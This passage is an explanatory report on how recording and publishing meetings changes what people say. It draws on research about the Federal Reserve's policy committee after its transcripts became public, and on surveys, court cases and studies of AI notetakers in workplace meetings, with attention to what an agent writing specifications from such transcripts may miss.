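Real users also have limited patience. A simulated developer answers the tenth question as carefully as the first, while Tom might start agreeing with whatever the agent suggests to get back to the accounts. In ClarEval, an agent loses marks for taking more turns, but the number of turns doesn't affect the quality of the simulated developer's answers.

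The biggest omission may be that all of these tests have a single user with a single set of requirements, while the refund policy belongs to three colleagues. If the agent asked whether a customer of ten years should get a refund on day 35, Renske would probably say yes and Tom no. A simulated user built from a finished specification would give one answer, because the disagreement was over before anyone wrote the specification.

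## The Federal Reserve's policy committee before and after its transcripts were published

The *Federal Open Market Committee* (FOMC), which sets US interest rates, has to turn the views of 19 people into one instruction. The 19 are the seven governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, and the presidents of its twelve regional banks. All of them take part in the discussion, but only twelve can vote at a time. They meet eight times a year and send a written instruction, the *directive*, to the trading desk at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The desk carries it out by buying and selling government securities to steer the *federal funds rate*, the interest rate on overnight loans between banks.

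The committee also provides unusually good evidence on whether people talk differently when they expect outsiders to read their words. In October 1993 most of its members learned that staff had kept transcripts of their meetings since the 1970s. From then on, they expected the public to read what they said.

### A vague directive and a manager who heard the debate

Someone with only the directive would often have struggled to act on it. Broida (1961), in *The Language of Clause (b), 1957-60*, reviewed four years of directives for the Federal Reserve Board, where he worked on the research staff. The committee tended to signal what it wanted by how it chose and ordered stock phrases, such as "fostering sustainable growth", that it could have endorsed at any time, but it didn't do this consistently. In 1957 the wording stayed the same for 11 meetings in a row while the members' wishes changed.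 In March they wanted the desk to resolve doubts in favour of more restraint on credit, and in September in favour of less.

Broida thought the public might have been at least as well informed if the published records had left out every mention of the directive's main clause. Readers learned more from the records' summaries of the discussion and the consensus.

The desk could carry out the committee's decisions because its manager sat in the meeting. According to Broida, the manager relied more on the discussion and the chairman's summing-up than on the directive, and could consult the committee or its staff every day. Broida was concerned with what the public could learn and didn't assess how well the directive worked as an instruction, partly because the desk got so much of its information in other ways.

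*A History of the Asymmetric Policy Directive*, by Thornton and Wheelock, traces the wording from 1983 to 1999, when it became more specific. The first two examples below are from Broida, and the rest are from Thornton and Wheelock.

| Date | Wording | What the members wanted |
|---|---|---|
| January 1957 | Restrain inflation "while recognizing unsettled conditions" in the markets | Somewhat tighter credit |
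| November 1957 | Foster growth without inflation "by moderating the pressures on bank reserves" | Moderately easier credit |
| February 1983 | Keep the existing restraint, though "lesser restraint would be acceptable" if money growth slowed appreciably | Possible easing, but no tightening, before the next meeting |
| July 1997 | "Somewhat greater" restraint "would" be acceptable, and "slightly lesser" restraint "might" be | No change yet, but a tightening more likely than an easing |
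| October 1999 | Keep the federal funds rate at "around 5-1/4 percent" | No change yet, but an increase more likely than a cut |

The transcript of the February 1983 meeting shows how much a directive could leave out. Some members wanted to lower interest rates at once, while others worried that the money supply was growing too fast. Paul Volcker, the chairman, said that "how we condense all that into a directive is the problem". He suggested the sentence about lesser restraint, which was meant to guide action if circumstances changed, as an army's intent statement is. When he asked whether the members wanted to rule out tightening, several said yes, and Governor Charles Partee thought the wording already ruled it out. Volcker also explained that the desk wouldn't have to ease if the economy suddenly took off.

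A manager who had heard this exchange knew that tightening was ruled out and easing was optional. Someone who had read only the directive could easily have missed that tightening was ruled out. Governor Lyle Gramley wanted the committee to specify how far money growth had to slow, but the others preferred to leave out the numbers. Thornton and Wheelock think the conditional wording helped the two sides agree. If so, the vagueness was useful to the committee, but the manager had to work out what the two sides had agreed on.

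The committee's public statements had mentioned a figure for the federal funds rate since July 1995, according to Money and Banking's *FOMC communication what a long strange trip its been*. By Thornton and Wheelock's account, the committee didn't put a figure in the directive, its written instructions to the desk, until August 1997. In the meantime, the desk's manager presumably knew the figure from the meetings.

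The target itself now needs little interpretation. In October 2026 it was 3¾ to 4 percent, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026). But Thornton and Wheelock point out that the directive deliberately left the choice of trades to the desk even after it included a number. The Minneapolis Fed's *Come with me to the FOMC* describes a 1998 meeting where the manager, Peter Fisher, gave the first substantive presentation. The manager therefore still attended, but the direct evidence that managers used the debate to interpret the directive comes from Broida and dates from 1961.

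### What members learned in October 1993

Members had long known that staff taped the meetings to help write the minutes, but believed that staff then erased the tapes. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) reports that staff did record over the tapes, but first typed up a nearly verbatim transcript and put a copy in an archive.

The archive became known because Henry Gonzalez, a member of Congress, was angry about the Federal Reserve's secrecy and about leaks to the markets. Most committee members found out about the transcripts on 15 October 1993, during a conference call to prepare for a hearing. Four had learned of them earlier that year. Alan Greenspan, then chairman, argued against releasing any verbatim record. He had told Congress that members needed to test half-formed ideas, and that publication could reduce the record to "a sterile set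 of bland pronouncements".

The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay. It didn't formally extend this to future meetings until February 1995, but Hansen and colleagues think members expected it from November 1993. The Fed kept recording its meetings. At the 1998 meeting that the Minneapolis Fed describes, a green light showed that the recorder was on. Since the change was in who members expected to read their words, comparing the two periods can't show what happens when someone starts taping a conversation.

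Economists call this a *natural experiment* because an outside event, not a researcher, changed one condition. Congress forced the change, and most members had no time to prepare for it. If the committee had chosen to publish because its debates were already becoming more formal, it would be much harder to tell whether publication had any effect.

### Two reasons to speak differently

Hansen and colleagues expected publication to matter mainly because committee members care about their reputations. After a five-year delay, a transcript is nearly useless to someone trading on next month's interest rate, but former colleagues, politicians and future employers can still use it to judge each member's competence.

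Publishing the transcripts could have two effects. Under the *discipline effect*, members prepare better because an ignorant remark will eventually be public. Under the *conformity effect*, members who are unsure of their own judgement stay close to the group, because being wrong alone looks worse than being wrong with others. In some economic models, people who know how good they are do the opposite and exaggerate their differences to look clever.

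Newcomers should react most strongly to either pressure, because outsiders know less about their ability. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, said that a young president with a career and family to think of would be more moderate in opposing the governors. If publication changed newcomers' behaviour more than their experienced colleagues', concern for reputation would be a plausible reason.

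### Turning the transcripts into numbers

Hansen and colleagues studied two parts of each meeting separately. Discipline was most likely in the discussion of the economy, where members presented information they had gathered over several weeks. Conformity was more likely in the policy discussion, where Greenspan proposed a decision first and the others had to respond.

Some of the measures are simple counts of words, questions, numbers and *statements*, meaning each time a member spoke. To measure what people talked about, Hansen and colleagues used a *topic model*, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. It treats every document as a mixture of topics:

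```
p(v in d) = Σₖ θ(d, k) × β(k, v)
```

Here *p* is the probability that a word in document *d* is the word *v*, *θ* is the share of the document devoted to topic *k*, and *β* is the probability of *v* within that topic. Suppose a member spends half a speech on inflation, where "price" makes up 10% of the words, and half on trade, where it makes up 2%. The expected share of "price" in the whole speech is then 6%. In practice, the program is given only the words and has to estimate the topics and their shares.

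The main analysis used 40 topics, not all of them relevant to disagreements about policy. Ellen Meade had earlier read the transcripts from 1989 to 1997 and recorded 1,205 instances of a member agreeing with Greenspan's proposal or preferring a higher or lower rate. Hansen and colleagues used her records to select the topics that best predicted disagreement, 12 for the economic discussion and 10 for the policy discussion. They also used a member's choice of topics to estimate how likely that member was to voice no dissent.

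They then compared the four years before the change with the four years after it, using the 19 members who were serving at the time. A simple comparison of averages could pick up anything else that changed in those years. They therefore also estimated this equation:

```
y(i, t) = α(i) + δ(t) + η × experience(i, t)
          + φ × after(t) × experience(i, t) + error
```

For example, *y* might be the number of questions that member *i* asked at meeting *t*. *α* accounts for each member's usual habits, and *δ* for anything that affected everyone at a meeting, such as a recession. *Experience* is the number of years the member had worked at the Federal Reserve, and *after* is 1 from November 1993 and 0 before. The result of interest is *φ*, which shows whether the difference that experience makes changed after publication became likely.

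### Fewer questions and longer speeches

The table gives the average change, then how much a newcomer's change differed from that of someone with 20 more years at the Federal Reserve. The last column is a *placebo test*, which repeats the newcomer comparison using a made-up date for the transcript change, October 1990. A large effect there would suggest that newcomers were already diverging from their colleagues. All figures are percentages of the average before the real or made-up date, and an asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5% level.

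| Measure | Average change | Extra change for newcomers | Placebo: extra change for newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Economic discussion** | | | |
| Numbers mentioned | +53.2%* | +48.1%* | +47.5% |
| Share of talk about data | −0.7% | +24.3%* | −17.5% |
| **Policy discussion** | | | |
| Words | +29.9%* | +17.3% | +53.8%* |
| Statements | −15.7%* | −33.7%* | −18.7% |
| Questions | −29.4%* | −52.1%* | −24.3% |
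| Numbers mentioned | +44.6%* | +77.8%* | −27.4% |
| Estimated chance of voicing no dissent | −1.3% | +3.5%* | −0.1% |

On average, members spoke about five times in each policy discussion, down from about six, but used more words. They asked fewer questions and mentioned more numbers. Hansen and colleagues interpret this as a shift from back-and-forth debate towards scripted speeches, which is close to what Greenspan had feared.

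Newcomers changed more than their experienced colleagues. In the economic discussion, they talked more about data, and their topics differed more from everyone else's. This fits the discipline effect, because people who prepare more have more to add. In the policy discussion, they made fewer statements, asked fewer questions and kept to a narrower range of topics, which looks more like conformity.

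The placebo test supports some of these results better than others. Newcomers' extra use of numbers in the economic discussion was almost as large around the placebo date, October 1990, when nothing had changed. Hansen and colleagues consider this placebo result noise because it isn't statistically significant. They may be right, but a placebo effect that large makes the increase weak evidence of discipline. The increases in talk about data and in numbers during the policy discussion are more convincing, because the placebo effects go in the opposite direction. For statements and questions, the placebo effects are about half as large as the real ones and go in the same direction, so some of the apparent retreat from debate may have had another cause.

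### Whether newcomers became more influential

Members who prepare better give the committee more information, but they may withhold some of it to conform. Hansen and colleagues measured members' influence to try to find out which effect was larger. They reasoned that if a member says something informative, other members should take up the same topics later.

For each pair of members, the researchers compared one person's topics in the economic discussion with the other's topics in the policy discussion that followed. They also compared topics in one meeting's policy discussion with those in the next. A member scored higher if influential colleagues took up their topics. Google's original method for ranking web pages similarly gave more weight to links from important pages.

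After publication became likely, newcomers gained influence relative to experienced members. Within a meeting, the difference was 1.8% to 6.7%, depending on how Hansen and colleagues measured topic similarity. Between meetings, it was 0.8% to 5.5% for the whole committee and 1.6% to 12.4% for Greenspan alone. When they tested a made-up change in 1990, they found no significant effect. They conclude that discipline mattered at least as much as conformity, but don't claim that interest-rate decisions improved.

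This measure can't distinguish a person who persuades colleagues from one who anticipates them. The committee often discusses the same subjects at successive meetings, so a newcomer who started sticking to everyone else's subjects would look more influential at the next meeting without having influenced anyone. Conformity could therefore produce some of the gain between meetings.

That explanation works less well within a meeting, because newcomers' topics in the economic discussion had become less like their colleagues'. Even there, the model can show that two people talked about inflation, but not whether the second accepted or rejected the first one's argument. The results are reasonable evidence that newcomers brought more material to the meetings, but weaker evidence that the gain outweighed the lost debate.

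### Whether members disagreed less

In a 2008 study of the same event, Meade and David Stasavage had reached a less favourable conclusion. They found that members became less likely to disagree aloud with the chairman once they knew about the transcripts. They measured disagreement by reading what members said. Votes would have shown little of it, because they were usually unanimous or nearly so even when members had argued.

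Hansen and colleagues found mixed results on dissent. Their topic-based estimate shows no significant change for the average member, but a newcomer's chance of voicing no dissent rose by about three percentage points relative to an experienced colleague's. The same comparison using Meade and Stasavage's record of dissent also suggested that newcomers dissented less, but the result wasn't significant. The evidence that newcomers conformed therefore comes more from their silence and narrower choice of topics than from observed agreement with Greenspan.

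Bailey and Schonhardt-Bailey (2009), in *Deliberation and Monetary Policy*, also used software to analyse the transcripts, comparing 1979–81, 1991–93 and 1997–99. They found that deliberation had clearly declined by the late 1990s, while members spent more effort studying the economy. This is consistent with the move from debate to prepared speeches. But inflation was also much lower by then, so members may have had less to argue about. The committee also had different chairmen in the first period, though Greenspan chaired it in both later ones.

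In *How Natural Language Processing Will Improve Central Bank Accountability and Policy*, Calomiris and Mamaysky (2020) put more weight on votes. They cite the following count of dissents from 1957 to 2013.

| Period | Dissents by presidents | Dissents by governors |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–1993 | 169 (4.6 a year) | 204 (5.5 a year) |
| 1994–2013 | 72 (3.6 a year) | 4 (0.2 a year) |

The governors almost stopped dissenting, while the presidents dissented only a little less often than before. Calomiris and Mamaysky accuse the governors of settling embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting to keep them out of the votes. Laurence Meyer, who became a governor in 1996, lends this some support. He recalled that Greenspan would visit each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which decision he favoured. Governors and the chairman work in Washington, while most presidents travel there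 for the meeting.

But Meyer joined after the change, so we can't tell from his account whether it made the visits more common. The committee had been publishing its votes since long before 1993, so publishing transcripts gave members a new reason to watch their words but much less new reason to avoid dissenting. The near-disappearance of governors' dissents therefore probably had other causes as well. Hansen and colleagues point out that the committee broadly follows a federal open-government law that discourages the whole group from meeting in advance, though this doesn't rule out private conversations.

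If members did settle disagreements during Greenspan's visits, the transcript would be accurate but would omit the most useful part of the deliberation. The refund transcript similarly omitted Renske's remark about long-standing customers, because she made it after the recorder was off.

Two findings about who changed most seem to conflict but can both be right. Sandra Cannon, cited by Calomiris and Mamaysky, found that after 1993 governors cut their comments much more than presidents did. Hansen and colleagues found stronger results when they left out every governor except the chairman. Cannon compared the two groups' average behaviour, whereas Hansen and colleagues compared new and experienced members. Governors as a group may therefore have become quieter while, among the presidents, newcomers changed most.

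Committee members can still dissent openly under the present rules. In October 2026 Governor Lisa Cook and a regional president, Beth Hammack, voted against leaving interest rates unchanged because they wanted to raise them. According to *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented* (Gioino, 2026), no governor and president had dissented together for 34 years.

### Other things that changed in the 1990s

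Greenspan was chairman throughout the eight years that Hansen and colleagues compared, so a change of chairman can't explain their findings, though he may have become more dominant over that time. New members are a more serious problem, because the Clinton administration appointed governors with more academic backgrounds, who might naturally talk more about data. Hansen and colleagues therefore limited their main comparison to people already serving in October 1993. Their results were similar when they included everyone.

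The economy also affects how much people argue. During recessions, members made about 1.6 more statements each in the policy discussion. That difference is larger than the drop of about one statement each after publication became likely. Hansen and colleagues adjusted the averages for this, but such adjustments are imperfect. In the same years, economists were adopting more technical ways of discussing interest rates.

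The record also changed, because after 1993 staff "lightly" edited the transcripts to make them easier to follow. If they removed short interjections, the later meetings would seem to contain fewer statements even if people talked the same way. The comparison between newcomers and experienced members avoids this problem unless staff edited the two groups' statements differently.

The committee also began telling the public more about its decisions. Before 1994, it released its directive only after the next meeting (Federal Reserve, 2015), so traders had to guess at policy by watching the Fed's trading desk (Todd, 2016, *A Corollary of Accountability*). It first issued a statement straight after a meeting on 4 February 1994, three months after members began to expect their transcripts to be published. The statement announced a rate increase that investors hadn't expected, and the Dow Jones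 share index fell 2.4% that day (Rugaber, 2026, *Warsh's gamble*). Members who had seen this may have wanted to appear united even without the prospect of transcripts being published five years later.

These changes make the average figures hard to attribute to publication alone. The newcomer comparison is more reliable because anything that affected everyone equally would cancel out. But a new emphasis on unity might also have affected newcomers more, and the main comparison involves only 19 people on one committee. Publication probably made the discussion more scripted, though the exact percentages could easily be wrong.

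### What might apply to a private meeting

Recording an ordinary meeting may affect people differently from publishing the FOMC's transcripts. FOMC members have public careers, weeks to prepare and staff who provide forecasts. Three colleagues discussing hampers at an online shop don't expect historians to study their views, and they may have no time to prepare, so they could become more cautious without becoming better informed. But a recording might reach their manager the same afternoon. Fear of the manager's reaction could affect them more than the prospect of publication in five years affects FOMC members, or less if they trust their manager.

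The type of change is more likely to carry over than its size. People who expect a critical reader have reason to prepare their main points and avoid questions that make them look ignorant. This could both help and hurt someone writing a specification. Tom might arrive with the spring's fraud figures and explain the €100 limit, which would supply the reason missing from the original transcript. But Ines might not risk an unfinished remark like "unless they turn up, you know", and the transcript would then contain no hint that spoiled hampers were an exception. A specification based on that transcript could still have high coverage and faithfulness.

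One way to limit the harm to debate is to publish only part of the discussion. The Bank of England's policy committee has tended to debate freely on the first day of its meetings and read prepared statements on the second. In 2015 it committed to publishing transcripts of only the second day, after an eight-year delay. Hansen and colleagues see this as a way to encourage preparation without discouraging debate. An agent that received only the second day's transcript would get clear positions and reasons but miss ideas that people had tried out and dropped.

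For decades the manager of the New York desk heard the whole debate while the public got a summary, so the agent and the public don't have to receive the same record. The shop could likewise give its agent the complete transcript and keep it from everyone else. But Renske, Tom and Ines would speak freely only if they believed that nobody else would ever read the transcript, as the FOMC's members believed until October 1993.

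## AI notetakers in workplace meetings

A participant in a video call may bring an *AI notetaker*, a program or device that records the conversation, transcribes it and uses a language model to summarise it. Such a tool can send out a recap and a to-do list seconds after an hour-long call ends, according to Bussewitz (2026) in *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use*.

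The transcript keeps far more than minutes would, including jokes, offhand comments and statements that the speaker quickly corrected, according to The Star's *All those AI notetakers?*. A marketing executive quoted in Reworked adds the banter that a human notetaker would know to leave out. But an agent needs some of this material. For example, Ines's "unless they turn up, you know" was an offhand comment that few people would have put in the minutes.

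The transcript can also reach people who weren't in the meeting. Reworked describes managers reviewing meetings they didn't attend, and warns against using the transcripts to judge performance. The company that makes the tool may also have a copy. Bussewitz reports that some companies resell the data or train their models on it, and that users often don't know where it goes or how long it is kept. By contrast, the Federal Reserve's committee members knew that their transcripts would not be made public for five years.

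### How many people have a notetaker in their meetings

The best-sampled figures come from Gallup, which surveyed 23,068 US employees in the third quarter of 2025. Of these, 45% used AI at work at least a few times a year, according to HR Grapevine's *Gallup report sees uneven growth in workplace AI use* (2025). Voronoi gives Gallup's figure for meeting assistants and transcription tools as 12%, but Gallup asked only employees who already used AI which types of tools they used, so the share of all employees is about 5%. By August 2026, the share using AI at work had risen to 53%, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, which has no newer figure for meeting tools.

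Far more people sit in meetings with a notetaker than use one themselves, since one user is enough to record everybody. KEYT's *AI notetakers have sat in on 1 in 3 US workers' meetings* reports that 33.4% of 500 employed US adults surveyed in July 2026 said a notetaker had been present in their meetings, and another 22.4% didn't know. A law firm paid for the survey, which used an online platform, so the exact share is somewhat uncertain. But the survey measured exposure to notetakers, which is what matters for how people talk.

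Of the 167 people who had been in a meeting with an AI notetaker, 34.7% said someone had always asked their permission, and 25.1% said nobody ever had. A columnist in The Irish Times (2026) recalls that, until about six months earlier, it was safe to assume nobody was recording a work call unless they said so. If people stop assuming this, they may become guarded in unrecorded meetings too. Others won't notice the notetaker and will talk as usual.

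### Four ways a record could change the conversation

The obvious experiment is to give similar groups the same decision to make and record only half of the groups. Hardly anyone seems to have done this with workplace meetings. One difficulty is that comparing what people said requires a record of the unrecorded groups too. Researchers could avoid this problem by giving each participant a fact that the others lack and checking whether the group's decision reflects those facts.

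Without such experiments, the evidence is mostly opinion and surveys.

| Possible cause | What it might do to the refund meeting | Evidence from workplace meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of a later reader | Renske doesn't admit that she bends the rules for old customers | Small survey and expert opinion |
| Legal exposure | Tom doesn't say which customer he suspects of fraud | Lawyers' anecdotes |
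| Speaking for the summary | Tom presents €100 as settled, although he has doubts | Opinion |
| Less need to take notes or repeat decisions | Nobody says "So, on the scan" | Surveys about note-taking, but nothing on repetition |

The fear that someone will read the record later is closest to what happened at the Federal Reserve, where publication seems to have encouraged both preparation and conformity. *Evidence-based recommendations for recorded-meetings policies* (Carradini, Getchell and colleagues, 2024) lists difficulty discussing sensitive issues among the drawbacks of recording. *Global Effects of Recording Online Meetings* (Harrison and Macchiarella, 2026) goes further and says that recording can have a "chilling" effect, but attributes this to unnamed qualitative studies.

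The effect might also go the other way. *Recorded Business Meetings and AI Algorithmic Tools* (Cardon, Ma and Fleischmann, 2023) discusses how software that analyses recorded meetings affects privacy and control. The tensions it identifies include both reduced and enhanced psychological safety, meaning people's confidence that they can speak up without suffering for it. A junior employee whose ideas are often credited to someone else might welcome a record.

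Even people who aren't afraid of being recorded may speak for the summary. If they know that software will extract the action items, they may start talking in action items. That would make the writer's job easier, but *The Room That Keeps Taking Notes*, an essay by codeplusconduct, argues that people who expect a searchable record also "phrase uncertainty like finished analysis" and ask fewer naive questions. This is plausible, but it would be hard to detect from a transcript, where a suppressed doubt looks the same as no doubt.

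Notetakers could improve a discussion by letting everyone concentrate on it. In a survey of 1,000 full-time workers, 41% named taking fewer notes themselves as a benefit, according to Tech.co's *Study*. Fortune repeats a claim that participation rises by 40% when AI takes the notes, but the claim can't be assessed without knowing how participation was measured. The Tech.co survey also found that 29% had skipped a meeting because they expected AI to cover for them. If Tom skips the meeting, nobody there can explain the €100 limit.

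People who trust the notetaker may also stop repeating decisions. Restatements like "So, on the scan" help software find a decision and give colleagues a chance to object. Losing them would make the specification worse, though no survey here included a question about whether people repeat themselves less.

### Legal reasons to say less

Lawyers warn that transcripts from AI notetakers can be used as evidence in lawsuits. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, including transcripts, through a process called *discovery*. According to The Star, an executive who boasts that an acquisition would help the company "dominate" could have that word quoted in an antitrust case. One lawyer it quotes removes notetakers from calls before the meeting starts. Another says that clients, especially public companies, have mostly stopped using them for board minutes, or at least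 no longer admit to using them.

A notetaker might also weaken *attorney–client privilege*, which keeps confidential legal advice out of court, because the tool's maker may have access to the conversation. Angelo (2026) quotes an adviser who says she has often seen clients lose privilege after a notetaker sent the notes to a group that included no lawyer. In February 2026 one federal judge ruled that a defendant's exchanges with Claude about his case weren't privileged, while another refused to order a woman representing herself to hand over her ChatGPT transcripts. Neither case involved a notetaker, and as of May the courts hadn't directly addressed whether using one voids the privilege.

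Clifford Chance's *When AI Joins the Meeting* (2026) describes an accidental disclosure at a New Jersey engineering firm. The firm dismissed a scientist, Lindsay Waninger, on a video call in February 2025. The AI notetaker kept recording her colleagues' conversation after she left, then sent her the transcript, in which someone hoped her replacement would be a "relatively strapping young man". She sued for sex discrimination in August 2026. In a separate case, a court held that the notetaker company Otter.ai had acted as a third-party eavesdropper because it used customers' conversations for its own commercial purposes.

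These cases give people good reason to be careful about what they say, but they don't show how many people are. Tom might never have heard of them. If he has, he may hesitate to name a customer he suspects of fraud, and the agent could then miss the one address it should look out for.

### Forty-one engineers who mostly agreed to recording

In *AutoMeet*, Baeuerle, Radyschevski and Pado (2025) asked people what would make them accept a notetaker. They designed a system for developers in automotive engineering, who reported spending about half their working time in meetings. Fewer than 40% of those meetings had minutes. The main reason the developers gave was lack of time, and eight said it was hard to write minutes while taking part in the discussion.

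The planned system has five steps.

1. **Recording.** The company's meeting software records the call.
2. **Transcription.** Whisper, a speech-recognition program, turns the audio into text on the company's own equipment.
3. **Summary.** GPT-4o writes a short and a long summary, with instructions to leave out names and other personal data.
4. **Check.** A person corrects the summary and removes any personal data that remains.
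5. **Storage and search.** The summary goes into a database, and a chatbot answers questions from the documents that the user has permission to see.

The researchers built only the summariser and the chatbot, and let developers try them on real meetings. Transcription was poor, with a word error rate of 23% for a clear recording of one speaker and 65% for a mixture of presentation and discussion. The software once transcribed "sintering", a way of making solid parts from powder, as "centering". A better speech recogniser would fix much of this, and the developers' views on recording matter more here.

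The survey drew 42 replies. One question asked whether people would agree to recording if the company used the recording only to create minutes and deleted it after processing. The 41 who answered averaged 1.59 on a scale from 1 (yes) to 4 (no), and at least half chose 1.

When asked for reasons not to record meetings, 12 people mentioned personal, sensitive or confidential information. Four felt vaguely uncomfortable, and four feared that someone would misuse the recording. Another four thought that recording inhibits open discussion and creative ideas. Four objected that it preserves statements the speaker never meant to be final, and one respondent wrote that they would not record their meetings.

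The last two objections are the most worrying for a specification because they concern half-formed ideas and tentative remarks. Few people raised them, but the question was open-ended, so others might have agreed with them if the survey had listed them. Agreeing to a recording also isn't evidence that someone will talk as they did before, since a person can say yes and then leave out the story about the mixers. Baeuerle and colleagues didn't compare what people said with and without the recorder.

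Some of the developers' wishes also conflict. They wanted the system to remove personal data but also to show whether a statement came from an intern or a senior expert. An agent also needs to know the speaker's role, because "Refund old customers anyway" means more from Renske, who runs customer service, than from Ines. A summary without names or roles would hide the difference.

### A meeting that felt better

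People's impressions of a meeting can improve without much change in their behavior. In *Observe, Ask, Intervene* (Houtti, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 68 students met online in 12 groups to rank 15 items by their usefulness to survivors in a lifeboat. Seven groups had an AI "co-host", a simple program that measured how long each person spoke and privately asked the quieter members whether they felt able to contribute. If they reported a problem, it sent the host, and sometimes the most talkative member, a chart of speaking times and advice.

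Groups with the co-host reported fewer problems with communication (p = 0.005) and with status (p = 0.04), but rated discussion quality and teamwork about the same as the other groups did. The advice had little effect. Two of the three talkative members the researchers interviewed had missed every message, and the third explained the criticism away. The host who spoke the most, for 68.7% of the meeting, felt that nobody was "hogging the talking time".

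Houtti and colleagues concluded that the co-host's presence, and perhaps its questions, led people to rate their meetings more highly but did not improve their behaviour. That conclusion rests mainly on 18 interviews. The ratings are also weaker evidence than their p-values imply, because the tests treated the students as independent even though members of a group attended the same meeting. Speaking times did become more balanced in a follow-up with 28 people, *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams* (2026), in which an agent pointed out where people's behaviour conflicted with their values.

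Interviewees in the first study said they didn't mind the co-host observing them. But the researchers also recorded the groups that had no co-host, and told everyone beforehand that they would be recorded, so the study can't show how being recorded affects people. The students also had little at stake. One pointed out that a boss who disliked you could use the speaking times against you.

Questions like the co-host's may be another way to learn what people leave unsaid. One quiet member expected to be more honest with the co-host than with a person, because it was "an inanimate being". An agent could ask Ines privately whether the hamper rule has exceptions, though she might not explain much. Of the 17 students who received the co-host's questions, 14 answered at least one, but only one wrote any feedback for the host when invited to.

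### Read AI's missing comparison

Read AI, which sells a notetaker, has published a much larger study with more encouraging results. In *Power Dynamics in Meetings*, Hinds analysed 159,870 virtual and hybrid meetings that the company's software recorded over 60 days. Managers spoke only about 3% more than non-managers, adjusted for how many of each were present. Women spoke about 9% more than men, after a similar adjustment. Hinds suggests that people share speaking time more fairly when they know software is recording what they say.

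All of these meetings had the notetaker, so the study has no unrecorded meetings for comparison. Hinds compares the results with "prior research", which found that senior people and men tend to dominate. But much of that research took place in other settings, such as scientific conferences, and companies that buy meeting analytics may already have cared more about letting everyone speak. Hinds acknowledges that the notetaker may not be the cause of the results. Read AI's chief executive is less careful in the press release, *With AI in Meetings, Women Speak Up 9% More Than Men* (2026), saying that AI "can do the work that organizational training never could".

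One of the study's findings counts against its explanation. In hybrid meetings, people in the conference room spoke more than five times as much as those who joined remotely, even with the notetaker present. Hinds suggests that people in a room forget about the software. They may, but then equal participation is explained by the notetaker's presence, and unequal participation by people forgetting it is there.

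Read AI could test this by turning off the transcripts and summaries for a random selection of each team's meetings while still measuring who spoke. Even a clear result would be weak evidence about candour, because a junior employee can talk for her share of the meeting without disagreeing with her manager.

### What each remedy costs the agent

Several remedies could make people more willing to speak freely, but each removes something that an agent might need.

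| Remedy | What the speakers gain | What the agent may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the recording and transcript after extracting the instructions | Nobody can look up their exact words later | Reasons that the summary missed, and any means of checking it |
| Pause the recorder | They can discuss one sensitive matter in private | The reasons behind the most sensitive rules |
| Have speakers approve the text | They can correct errors and withdraw remarks | Doubts and disagreements that look bad in writing |
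| Record only the closing summary | They can argue freely before it | Rejected options, and any reason that nobody repeats |

Respondents to the AutoMeet survey rated three of these on a scale from 1 (must have) to 6 (not important). An easy way to start and stop recording scored 1.76. Deletion and compulsory approval of the minutes both scored 2.58, although in AutoMeet one person would approve the minutes, not every speaker. Respondents seem to have cared more about control during the meeting than about promises of what happens afterwards.

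They may have been right to worry about promises. As at the Federal Reserve, deleting the audio would do little for Renske if the shop kept every word as text. Deleting both would protect her, but leave the agent with only what the summary included. That could be a serious loss, since ordinary keyword search through original messages beat most of the memory systems that stored extracts. The shop could reduce the loss by deleting the transcript only after the agent has asked its questions and the colleagues have answered them.

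A pause does less damage if the transcript marks it. The agent would then have a record that the colleagues had discussed refund limits in private, and could refer unusual cases to them. The transcript had no such mark for Renske's remark about long-standing customers. Someone also has to remember to pause, and Waninger's former colleagues did not.

Approval would catch a transcript that turned "does matter" into "doesn't matter", an error that worries lawyers. It would also let Tom add a mention of the fraud. But he might tidy up "Well, I suppose it could pay when the courier scans the parcel" into a firm recommendation, and the agent would have no record of his doubts. Keeping the original wording beside the approved text would preserve those doubts, but it would also bring back the problem for Tom.

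Recording only the closing summary fits Harrison and Macchiarella's advice that minutes should capture outcomes, not every word. Baeuerle and colleagues similarly suggest recording presentations and taking notes on the discussion by hand. Recording only the summary works for an agent only if people include their reasons in it. Tom could say "Refunds up to €100, because of the mixers last spring" in a few seconds, but he is unlikely to give the reason unless someone asks.
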